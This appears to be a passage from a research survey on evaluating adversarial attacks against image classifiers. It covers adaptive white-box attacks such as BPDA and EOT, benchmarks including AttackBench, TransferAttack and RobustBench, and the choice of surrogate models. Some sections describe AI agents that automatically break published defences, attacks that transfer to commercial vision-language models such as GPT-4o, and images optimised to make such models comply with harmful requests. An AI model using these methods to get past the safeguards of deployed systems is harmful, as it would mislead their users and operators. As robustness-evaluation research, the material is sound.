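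The test also requires the white-box attacker's set of permitted changes to contain the other attacker's set. A random attack at 4/255 can expose a weak white-box search at 8/255, but a random attack at 16/255 can't, because its successes may lie outside the white-box budget. A targeted white-box attack can also score below an untargeted transfer attack without failing the test, because targeted attacks are harder. The CADE rates against the undefended ResNet-50 are in the expected order on both datasets. A reversal would have proved little, because the random version may make larger changes than the white-box one.

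### Adaptive evaluation

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Athalye and colleagues examined nine uncertified defences that had been presented as robust to white-box attacks at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets the defenders had specified.

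Two white-box techniques are still standard. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) handles components that have no useful gradient, such as a filter that cleans up the image before classification. The attacker runs the real filter when computing the model's output, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Because a cleaned image looks much like the original, the approximation can be a function that returns its input unchanged. Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles defences that alter the input at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, so that the search follows the defence's average behaviour rather than its behaviour on a single draw.

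By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless circumvented all 13 that they studied, using only known tools. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, and usually consisted of gradient descent on a better-chosen loss. Many defenders had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

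Work with AI agents has since cast doubt on that conclusion. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 51 implementations of published defences and gave AI agents the papers and the code. At first the best agent broke 21% of them. The later, published version reports a success rate of 37% for an ensemble of agents, and 87% on defences rewritten as teaching exercises. The models tested, such as Claude Opus 4, are much less capable than current ones, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that invented white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and argues that every evaluation of a defence should include this kind of automated search for attacks.

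Some researchers now attack their own defences. *ATAC* (2025) presents a defence for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which corrects suspicious images during use. The paper includes two attacks with access to every component, including the threshold that triggers the correction. One is designed to trigger the correction while raising the loss of the whole system, so that the correction becomes part of the attack.

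Results vary even among similar defences. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. Under adaptive attack, one defence's robust accuracy collapsed, while two that produce more realistic reconstructions lost little. But at a budget of 16/255, gradients from a stand-in network sometimes gave a stronger attack than the true gradients. That violates the order test, so the plain white-box results at that budget overstate robustness.

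Adversarial training has survived adaptive evaluation better than most defences, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it scales poorly to large models. Defences for language models have done worse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports fully or substantially breaking 12 well-known defences of this kind.

### When every attack succeeds

The undefended CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but 0.0% under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A new attack that scores 100% against this model therefore only matches a standard tool. At this budget, an attack that needs changes of 1/255 gets the same score as one that needs 8/255, and no significance test on those scores can separate them. CADE's white-box success rate of 99.4% against an undefended model on Pendulum is also close to 100%, so no competing attack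 could beat it by more than 0.6 points.

Researchers can still tell such attacks apart by testing them on defended models, by measuring the smallest change each one needs, or by giving them all the same amount of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) does all three. It tests 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, seven of them defended, and limits each attack to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both predictions and gradient computations.

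Their score, called optimality, compares an attack with the best result that any tested attack achieved on each image. Let c be the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ the smallest budget at which the combined attacks break every image. Let A be the average size of the smallest successful change that the attack finds, counting images that the model already misclassified as zero and anything above ε₀ as ε₀. Let A* be the same average for the best of all the attacks. Then

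optimality = (c·ε₀ − A) / (c·ε₀ − A*).

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest changes that any attack finds are 1, 2, 3 and 4 levels. Then c is 1, ε₀ is 4 and A* is 2.5. An attack that needs 2, 2, 4 and 6 levels averages 3 after the 6 is capped at 4, so its optimality is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2.5), or 67%. Its success rate with an unlimited budget is still 100%. Cinà and colleagues rank attacks by their average optimality over the models.

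Their results show that attacks with saturated success rates can differ widely in optimality. On CIFAR-10, with the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many values change, two attacks both succeeded on every image when the budget was unlimited, but their optimality was 98.4% and 66.7%. With the ℓ∞ norm, the one-step gradient sign method succeeded on 97.6% of images but had an optimality of only 62.9%, while the targeted version of APGD had an optimality of 97.6%. No attack reached 100% optimality, which supports combining several attacks.

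Different implementations of the same attack also gave very different results. APGD's optimality for the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% in the original code but about 26% in another library. That library used five random starts instead of one, which exhausted the 2,000 passes before the attack had tried smaller budgets. On ImageNet with the ℓ∞ norm, the original code scored 39.1%, while a third library, which used the DLR loss by default, scored 97%. A paper that reports beating APGD therefore needs to specify the implementation and settings it used.

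Optimality measures an attack only against the others in the comparison. If a defence hampers all of them, the best will still score close to 100%, even if much smaller adversarial changes exist. Cinà and colleagues included only gradient-based attacks, the kind that masked gradients hamper.

### The hardest public targets

For each model, RobustBench records the AutoAttack result and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. These were the two highest-ranked entries for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in December 2026, both with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A WideResNet is a convolutional network with unusually wide layers.

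| Dataset | Model | No attack | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same model with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | The same model with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse is an operation added after training that removes small variations in the network's internal values. Under AutoAttack, it seems to improve both models' robustness by about two points. But under APGD with BPDA, both models are slightly less robust than they were without MeanSparse.

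Another entry, a defence that adds a neural differential equation to an existing robust model, also fails the order test. It scores 71.28% under AutoAttack, but adding a transfer attack computed on the existing model lowers the score to 64.20%. AutoAttack therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 7% of the test images.

The newest entries on both boards date from 2024, and later defences may be stronger. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the same two WideResNets as the leaders. For other budgets, Bunzel reports accuracies under AutoAttack of up to 64% on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and 87.28% for a MeanSparse model on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The CIFAR-10 figure may be a few points too high if BPDA works as well under ℓ2 as it did under ℓ∞.

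## Transfer evaluation from a surrogate to an unseen victim

A transfer rate depends on both the surrogate and the victim model. CADE's 47.0% transfer rate on CelebA, for example, was measured with a VGG-16 surrogate and a ResNet-50 victim, and a different surrogate could have given a very different rate.

### Why attacks transfer

Models trained on similar data tend to rely on some of the same features, so a change that damages those features can mislead more than one model. Even weak agreement between models can be enough, as in an example with two linear models of the kind Goodfellow and colleagues used. Suppose all the weights have the same size m, but the two models' weights have the same sign for only 60% of the n pixels. If an attacker changes every pixel by ε in the direction that works against the surrogate, the surrogate's output shifts by εmn. On the victim, 60% of the changes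 push the output in the intended direction and 40% push it back, so the net shift is 0.2εmn. This is a fifth of the white-box shift, but for a CIFAR-10 image it is still about 11 times the typical shift from random changes of the same size.

Real classifiers aren't linear, and their gradients change as the attack proceeds. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* that networks of different designs can be about equally accurate and still have very different decision boundaries. An attack that closely follows one network's gradients can therefore end at a point that misleads only that network. Researchers call this overfitting to the surrogate.

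Wang and colleagues' results show overfitting to the surrogate. Taking the gradient-sign step ten times (I-FGSM) instead of once raises the success rate on the ResNet-50 surrogate from 49.2% to 99.6%, but lowers it from 54.6% to 36.5% on a VGG-16 and from 11.9% to 7.5% on the vision transformer ViT. The one-step attack succeeds more often on VGG-16 than on its own surrogate, so a transfer rate also depends on how fragile the victim is.

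### Momentum, transformed inputs and ensembles

Most remedies for overfitting to the surrogate average several gradients. If the surrogate's gradient has a part that other models share and a part specific to the surrogate, averaging related gradients keeps the shared part and cancels some of the rest.

The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) averages over the steps of the attack:

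g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇L(x_t, y) / ‖∇L(x_t, y)‖₁

x_{t+1} = Proj(x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1})).

g is a running total of past gradients, and μ sets how much of the old total to keep. Dividing by the ℓ1 norm gives the gradient the same overall size at each step. Suppose μ is 1 and one pixel's gradient over four steps is 3, −1, −1 and 3 in some small unit. I-FGSM moves the pixel up, down, down and up, so it ends where it started. In MI-FGSM the running total is 3, 2, 1 and 4, so the pixel moves up every time.

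Momentum raises I-FGSM's success rate from 36.5% to 57.9% on VGG-16 and from 7.5% to 14.5% on ViT. Some of the gain may come from larger perturbations rather than better directions, because a pixel that keeps changing in the same direction uses more of its perturbation budget.

A second approach averages over altered copies of the image. The diverse inputs method (DIM, or DI) resizes the image at random and pads it before computing the gradient. With m copies, the attack follows

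g = (1/m) · Σ_j ∇L(T_j(x), y),

where T_j is the j-th random transformation. A change that works only at one exact alignment of the pixels adds little to this average. Adding DIM to MI-FGSM raises the rate on ViT from 14.5% to 27.5%. OPS, which combines many transformations with random changes to the adversarial example, reaches 90.6%.

Ensemble attacks raise the combined loss of several surrogates. If the parts of their gradients specific to each model were independent, averaging four surrogates would halve the typical size of those parts. In real networks these parts are correlated, especially within one family, so averaging reduces them less. When Wang and colleagues attacked four convolutional networks at once, the adversarial examples fooled four vision transformers 54.4% of the time on average, compared with 22.8% for MI-FGSM on the ResNet-50 alone. MBA, which samples variants of the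 surrogate from an approximate Bayesian posterior, reached 71.0%.

Attackers can also disrupt the surrogate's internal activations instead of its output. Zhao and colleagues found that disrupting the middle layers works best. They suggest that the last layer is too specific to one model, while early layers mostly capture colours and textures.

Several newer attacks search for flat peaks, where the loss stays high even if the image changes slightly, on the theory that a slightly different model would also have a high loss there. MEF, the most successful of these, has an average success rate of 77.5% over the models in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. In *Transferability Bound Theory*, Fan, Li and colleagues question the common belief that flatness makes adversarial examples transfer. We can't tell from MEF's score whether flatness improves transfer, because MEF also samples gradients at neighbouring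 points, which could help for the same reason as any other averaging.

### The TransferAttack benchmark

Wang and colleagues built their benchmark, TransferAttack, to test more than a hundred attacks under common settings. It uses 1,000 images from a dataset compatible with ImageNet and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, four times the usual budget for testing ImageNet defences. Most attacks use a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The benchmark reports success rates on 13 models:

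- Four convolutional networks: the ResNet-50 itself, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3.
- Four vision transformers: ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin.
- Five defences: an adversarially trained network, randomised smoothing (which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote), and HGD, NRP and DiffPure, which try to remove the attacker's change before classification.

The table gives untargeted success rates for seven attacks. VMI-FGSM adds gradients from nearby points to MI-FGSM. The last column leaves out the white-box result on the ResNet-50.

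| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained | DiffPure | Average of 13 | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 40.0% | 15.8% | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% | 8.7% | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% | 13.3% | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| DIM | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 41.4% | 19.9% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
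| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% | 41.9% | 22.9% | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 47.6% | 44.3% | 77.5% | 75.7% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% | 88.9% | 91.2% | 90.4% |

Success on the surrogate barely predicts transfer. The success rates of I-FGSM and OPS differ by 0.2 points on the ResNet-50 surrogate but by 83.1 points on ViT, an unseen victim. Including surrogates in the average raises it most for ensembles. The basic four-network ensemble averages 66.8% over all 13 models but 52.2% over the nine it didn't attack directly.

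Many later methods don't beat earlier ones. DEM, a 2020 extension of DIM, averages 68.1%. Three later methods that also transform the input average less, with Admix (2021) at 56.6%, PAM (2023) at 55.8% and LPM (2024) at 39.7%. ANA, a 2025 method that modifies the surrogate, averages 38.2%, no better than plain MI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons in the original papers, some of which left out the strongest related methods or compared input transformations only with attacks that change the gradient computation.

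Methods with similar average success rates can also differ widely against a particular victim. TIM, which smooths the gradient to imitate shifting the image, averages 38.8%, about the same as MI-FGSM. The two are nearly equal on ViT, but TIM succeeds 32.3% of the time against DiffPure, compared with 13.3% for MI-FGSM.

The benchmark comes with advice on four matters that papers often neglect:

- Researchers should compare attacks within a category and then test how well attacks from different categories combine. An input transformation added to momentum will often beat momentum alone, but that doesn't make the transformation better than its rivals.
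- They should use the updated ResNet weights in torchvision, a widely used library of image models. The updated versions had stronger data augmentation during training and are more robust, so rates measured on the old weights may be too high.
- They should save adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them.
- They should report computing costs, because many recent attacks gain their advantage by computing gradients on many copies of each image.

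Attacks work with fractional pixel values, which are rounded when the image is saved as a PNG. With the benchmark's step size of 1.6 levels, a pixel that moves up twice from 100 reaches 103.2, and the file stores 103. Rounding changes a value by at most half a level, which is small next to a budget of 16 levels but could undo an attack that only just succeeds. JPEG compression can change values by more and push some of them outside the budget, so researchers should measure both the success rate and the size of the change on the saved file.

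### Equal computation and different rankings

Zhao and colleagues tested 23 attacks against ordinary models and 11 defences, using 5,000 ImageNet images that four convolutional networks had all classified correctly. They found that the number of transformed copies could change which attack had the higher success rate. With an Inception-v3 surrogate and a ResNet-50 victim, the VT attack succeeded on 68.62% of images using 20 copies, while the DI attack succeeded on 65.38% using one. When DI also used 20 copies, it succeeded on 76.46%.

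The number of steps also affects the transfer rate. Momentum attacks converged within ten steps, and running them longer sometimes lowered their transfer rates, while other attacks needed more steps to converge. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the transfer rate against the number of steps. TransferAttack runs its iterative untargeted attacks for ten steps, which suits momentum attacks but may understate the transfer rates of attacks that converge more slowly.

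The two benchmarks rank DI and Admix, an attack that blends in a little of another image, differently. Wang and colleagues report a higher average for Admix, 56.6% to 49.6%. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, DI fooled a DenseNet-121 on 99.0% of images and Admix on 86.7%. Both rankings may be right for their own settings. Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of copies and tested each attack's core technique alone, while Wang and colleagues added the transformations to MI-FGSM. If a new attack beats DI in only one of these settings, that is not enough evidence that its transformation is better in general.

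Using equal settings can also put an attack at a disadvantage. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a study of commercial image-recognition services, set the confidence parameter of the Carlini-Wagner attack to zero because the other attacks had no such parameter. A real attacker might do better with a higher value, which makes the attack continue until the wrong label leads by a wider margin. According to the paper, its conclusions about each attack hold only for the chosen settings.

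### Errors the victim would have made anyway

No untargeted attack in TransferAttack scores below 38.4% against the adversarially trained network, probably because the network already misclassifies nearly 40% of the unaltered images. But Wang and colleagues don't report the network's accuracy on those images.

Zhao and colleagues do report clean accuracy for other adversarially trained ImageNet models. One model misclassified 22.2% of unaltered images and 22.1% of images that PGD had altered using a ResNet-50 surrogate. Another, which also filters noise from its internal features, misclassified 18.6% of images both with and without the attack. For both models, almost all of the attack's apparent successes were errors the model also made on unaltered images.

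Suppose the floor in TransferAttack is 39%, and no attack corrects an existing error. A measured rate s then corresponds to a success rate of (s − 0.39)/0.61 among the images the network classified correctly before the attack. This gives about 1% for I-FGSM, 3% for MI-FGSM, 14% for MEF and 36% for OPS. The two lowest figures depend heavily on the assumed floor, but the difference between weak and strong attacks does not. Reporting each victim's clean accuracy would remove the need to assume a floor.

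### The choice of surrogate

These near-zero gains also reflect a poor choice of surrogate. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine attacks with defended and undefended surrogates in a study of 181 models. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table shows the average error rates of the defended victims. The defended surrogate is the one with median robustness to AutoAttack.

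| Dataset | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.28% | 14.82% | 21.28% |
| ImageNet | 28.34% | 30.04% | 32.56% |

On CIFAR-10, OPS was the most effective attack with an undefended surrogate, raising the defended models' error rate to 16.89%. With a defended surrogate, VNI-FGSM, a momentum attack that uses gradients from nearby points, raised it to 29.47%. An evaluation that used only undefended surrogates would therefore underestimate the loss of accuracy by 12.58 percentage points. For ImageNet, Fenaux and colleagues report an underestimate of 4.22 points.

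Zhao and colleagues found that an attack called RFA, using an adversarially trained surrogate, raised the error rate of an adversarially trained victim from 22.2% to 62.0%. None of the other attacks raised it above 26.0%.

A defended surrogate is usually the wrong choice against an undefended victim. On undefended CIFAR-10 models, switching to a defended surrogate cut the error rate under VNI-FGSM from 85.55% to 29.82%. The attacker would therefore like to know whether the victim has a defence, and Fenaux and colleagues use game theory to calculate what that knowledge is worth. These are the victims' error rates under VNI-FGSM on ImageNet:

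| Surrogate | Undefended victim | Defended victim |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces that the model is defended, the attacker chooses a defended surrogate and causes a 36.41% error rate. If the defender keeps the choice secret and deploys an undefended model 21.53% of the time, the expected error rate is 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker chooses, which is 0.34 percentage points lower. Secrecy helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by at most 1.04 points, so it matters far less than the attacker's choice of surrogate.

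Among defended surrogates, greater robustness didn't reliably improve transfer. A surrogate also doesn't have to be accurate for its attacks to transfer. Zhao and colleagues tested IAA, an attack that modifies a ResNet-50 so heavily that the network classifies only 34.9% of their images correctly. Attacks computed on this modified network fooled a DenseNet-121 99.5% of the time, compared with 79.6% for PGD on the original network.

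Swapping the surrogate and victim can also change the result. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) tested four models that match images with text, and found that good transfer from one model to another didn't guarantee similar transfer in reverse. An evaluation needs several surrogates, and each model should serve as both surrogate and victim where possible.

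### Targeted transfer

Targeted attacks transfer much less well than untargeted ones. Many changes can push an image out of its correct class, but a targeted attack has to add features that the victim associates with one particular wrong class. Wang and colleagues gave targeted attacks 300 steps instead of ten, yet the average success rate for OPS fell from 91.2% untargeted to 37.7% targeted. SU, an attack designed for targeted transfer, succeeded on every image against the ResNet-50 but on only 0.9% against ViT.

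L2T has the highest targeted average, 56.6%. It learns which transformations to combine, and is one of the general-purpose attacks that Wang and colleagues included for reference. The best method designed for targeted attacks, a trained generator called M3D, averages 46.8%. Wang and colleagues conclude that specialised attacks generally do better, but L2T is a clear exception.

OPS is the only targeted attack with more than a negligible success rate against the adversarially trained network. The benchmark lists that rate as 45.2%, more than twice the attack's targeted rate of 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why. The targeted rates for OPS are higher on all five defences than on any undefended victim, so they may be untargeted error rates entered by mistake. If so, the true targeted average for OPS is lower than 37.7%.

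### Commercial models

Commercial services often return several labels from their own vocabulary, so the researcher has to decide which ones count as correct. Zhao and colleagues sent adversarial images to Google Cloud Vision, an image-recognition service, and measured success rates from 55% for PGD to 94% for GAPF, a trained generator. They caution that these rates aren't directly comparable with their other results, because Google's labels differ from ImageNet's.

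The evidence is more mixed for commercial models that answer questions about images. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) shows examples in which GPT-4V described pictures of cats as dogs after the pictures were altered using the open model Florence-2. The paper reports no success rate, so it establishes only that such transfer can happen.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) examines why attacks on one image encoder often fail against a complete vision-language model. To succeed, the altered image must change the output of the victim's own encoder in a way that also changes the language model's answer. The paper compares the fifth of the image that matters most to each model. For CLIP-L, a common surrogate encoder, and LLaVA, an open vision-language model, these regions had an overlap score of 0.112, where 1 would mean identical regions. Two fifths chosen at random would score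 about 0.11, so the regions important to CLIP-L predicted those important to LLaVA no better than chance.

Their attack concentrates the change on regions that match a caption of the image, and it transferred better than earlier encoder attacks. The tests included the commercial models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4, all since superseded, on which ordinary transfer attacks were less effective. Part of the new attack's advantage may come from its budget, which limits the average change per pixel instead of the largest change. For example, with an average of 8 levels, an attack that spreads half its budget evenly and puts the other half on a tenth of the image can change pixels in that tenth by 44 levels and the rest by 4. A competing attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels could not change any pixel by more than 8.

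Some image attacks hardly transfer at all. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) recounts a 2024 finding by Schaeffer and colleagues that images optimised to make open vision-language models comply with harmful requests had little or no effect on other models, even when optimised on eight models at once. Text attacks on models from the same collection did transfer, and some worked as well on the victims as on the surrogates. The images may have failed partly because getting a model to comply with a particular request is closer to a targeted attack than an untargeted one.

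## Random interventions as an attack and as a baseline

How often a random change causes an error depends heavily on the type of change. Faint random noise changes few predictions, but randomly rotating and shifting the images cut one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93% to 61%.

### Noise, transformations and generating factors

Noise inside a norm ball changes each pixel value separately, within a budget. Its success rate means little without the norm, the budget and the shape of the noise distribution. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a standard CIFAR-10 classifier with three kinds of noise at the same nominal radius of 0.1. Of the images it classified correctly without noise, the classifier still got 61.7% right under uniform noise, 44.2% under Gaussian noise and 43.2% under Laplace noise. The file format can have an even larger effect. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural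 Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) found that an ImageNet network was 57% accurate on heavily noisy images held in memory, but 10% accurate on JPEG versions of them.

Random natural transformations, such as rotations, shifts and changes of pose or colour, alter the whole image in a coordinated way. The researcher has to give the range of each parameter and the distribution of the draws. A uniform draw between −30° and 30° exceeds 15° in either direction half the time, while a draw from a normal distribution centred on 0° with a standard deviation of 10° does so 13% of the time. Rotation also leaves empty corners. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, usually filled them with black but also tried reflecting the image at its border. Accuracy dropped significantly when a model trained with one filling was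 tested with the other.

A third option is to draw new values for the factors that generate the data, as the random version of CADE does. A report of such an attack should state which factors change, whether the attacker replaces the old values or adds noise to them, and whether factors that depend on the changed ones also change. With replacement, the size of the change depends on the original image. If the new value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average change is 0.5 when the original value is 0 and 0.25 when it is 0.5.

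### Why a random direction does little harm

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about random pixel changes is simpler when the change has a fixed ℓ2 length L, because the result no longer depends on how the weights are spread over the pixels. If a linear classifier computes w·x + b, a change r shifts the output by w·r. The largest shift is L‖w‖, which the attacker gets by pointing r along w.

A random direction is no more likely to point along w than along any other direction. The squared components of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in d dimensions each averages 1/d. The typical component along w is therefore 1/√d, and the typical shift is L‖w‖/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is again 1/55 of the shift from the chosen direction, and for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels it is 1/388.

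Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a random change to an input with d dimensions must typically be about √d times as long as the shortest effective change to alter a linear classifier's label. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, is not too curved. They also considered an attacker who finds the best change within a random m-dimensional subspace. This attacker needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one overall. When m is 1% of d, the factor is only 10, so searching even a small random subspace removes much of the protection that high dimension gives.

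A lucky random draw helps much less. About one draw in 100 shifts the output in the harmful direction by at least 2.33 times the typical amount. In a linear example with 2,500 dimensions, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports that random noise had to be at least 15 times as long as the smallest adversarial change to cause failure 1% of the time. The calculation above gives a ratio of 50/2.33, or about 21.

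The factor of √d assumes that the noise favours no direction. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, also analysed cases where this assumption fails. If a classifier uses only one pixel, uniform ℓ∞ noise is about as effective as an adversarially chosen change of similar size, because the other pixels don't matter. Gaussian noise is also more effective when it is concentrated in directions to which the classifier is sensitive.

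A rotation combined with a shift has only three parameters, and √3 is about 1.7, so the dimension argument gives no reason to expect random transformations, or random changes to a few generating factors, to be weak attacks.

### Errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples

Ford and colleagues used the same geometry in the other direction, to predict adversarial examples from errors in noise. If a linear model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy versions of an image, its nearest error is at an ℓ2 distance of

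−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to each value, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹ is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is at 0.23. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away from the original. A 1% error rate at that distance implies an error 24 times closer.

To test whether neural networks behave like linear models, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each image had a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most errors were close to the distance the linear model predicted, though the adversarially trained model's were somewhat farther away. In one ImageNet example, noise made a network label a picture of a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The linear model predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance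 of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack then found a different wrong label at 0.024, so a prediction based on one label can far exceed the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

They also applied a theorem that holds for any classifier. If the error rate in Gaussian noise is μ, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This guarantees adversarial examples near noisy images, but not near the clean original.

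Ford and colleagues recommend testing defences in noise, partly because this is much easier than finding the worst case. They tested several published ImageNet defences that were already known to produce misleading gradients, including JPEG compression and random resizing. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so the test would have given an early warning. But the test can also wrongly flag a defence that works. An adversarially trained digit classifier became more robust to small adversarial changes without becoming more accurate in noise.

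Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded that the two are independent after experiments on perturbations such as blur, noise and rotation. They disagree with Ford and colleagues less than it seems, because Ford and colleagues' strongest evidence concerns only Gaussian noise. Their results on other corruptions were mixed. For example, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%.

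The linear formula shows why average and worst-case robustness need separate tests, even for Gaussian noise. With σ = 0.1, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in ten billion increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.64. A million random draws would almost certainly produce no errors in the improved model, but an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.7 could still fool it.

### Rotations and shifts

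Engstrom and colleagues compared random and guided attacks that could all rotate an image by up to 30° and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10. The gradient attack took 200 steps. The grid search tried all 775 combinations of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary networks. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

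| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random draw | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Gradient, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Grid search | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

Ten random draws beat the gradient attack on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 one random draw was slightly better than the gradient attack. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and shift and found many low peaks, where a gradient search gets stuck. For MNIST they found large flat regions instead. An evaluation that used only the gradient attack would have put the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy at 63%, when the true figure was below 3%. The grid was probably fine enough to come close to the worst case, because *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations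 suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports only minor further drops in accuracy with a grid of 7,500 transformations.

The results from ten draws show that some images are much more vulnerable than others. A single draw removed about 34% of the CIFAR-10 network's correct answers. If every image had been equally vulnerable, ten draws would have reduced accuracy to about 1%, but it was still 20%.

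Training on random transformations improved average robustness much more than worst-case robustness on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 63.39% to 68.60% under one random draw, but only from 31.42% to 32.90% under grid search. Training on the worst of ten draws raised grid-search accuracy to 52.76%. Adversarial training against pixel changes did little for CIFAR-10, where grid-search accuracy was 6.02%, and lowered grid-search accuracy on MNIST to 1.20%.

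### Probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a prediction stays correct under a random change from a stated distribution. For an input x with the correct label y, and a change δ drawn from a distribution ω,

PR(x) = P(f(x + δ) = y).

When the intervention is a rotation or a new setting of a generating factor, the altered image replaces x + δ. If PR is averaged over the images that a model classified correctly before the intervention, one minus that average is the expected success rate of an attack that draws one random intervention per image.

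The average PR does not show how failures are distributed across images. A model with a PR of 95% on every image has the same average as one with a PR of 100% on 95% of images and 0% on the rest. Some researchers therefore also report the share of images whose PR reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 99%, that share is 0% for the first model and 95% for the second.

The simplest way to estimate PR is to draw n random changes and count the failures. Even if none fails, the true failure rate p could be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is close to 3. With no failures in 100 draws, the failure rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence, and lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws without a failure. The bound applies only to the distribution the researcher sampled.

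For very rare failures, plain sampling becomes impractical. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a method called multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. The method uses the margin from Carlini and Wagner's loss, which is negative while the model is right. It works as follows:

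1. Draw many random changes and compute this margin for each.
2. Set a level that the 10% of draws closest to an error reach, and discard the others.
3. Copy the surviving draws to restore the original number, then move each copy at random, rejecting any move that falls below the level.
4. Repeat with a higher level each time until the level reaches zero, where the model makes an error.
5. Multiply together the shares that survived each round.

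If 10% of the draws survive in each of eight rounds and 40% of those in the ninth are errors, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁸ × 0.4, or four in a billion.

Webb and colleagues tested multi-level splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 properties it was supposed to satisfy. Multi-level splitting found a violation of each of the 172, while plain random sampling missed eight of them even with ten billion samples per property. A typical run of multi-level splitting took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

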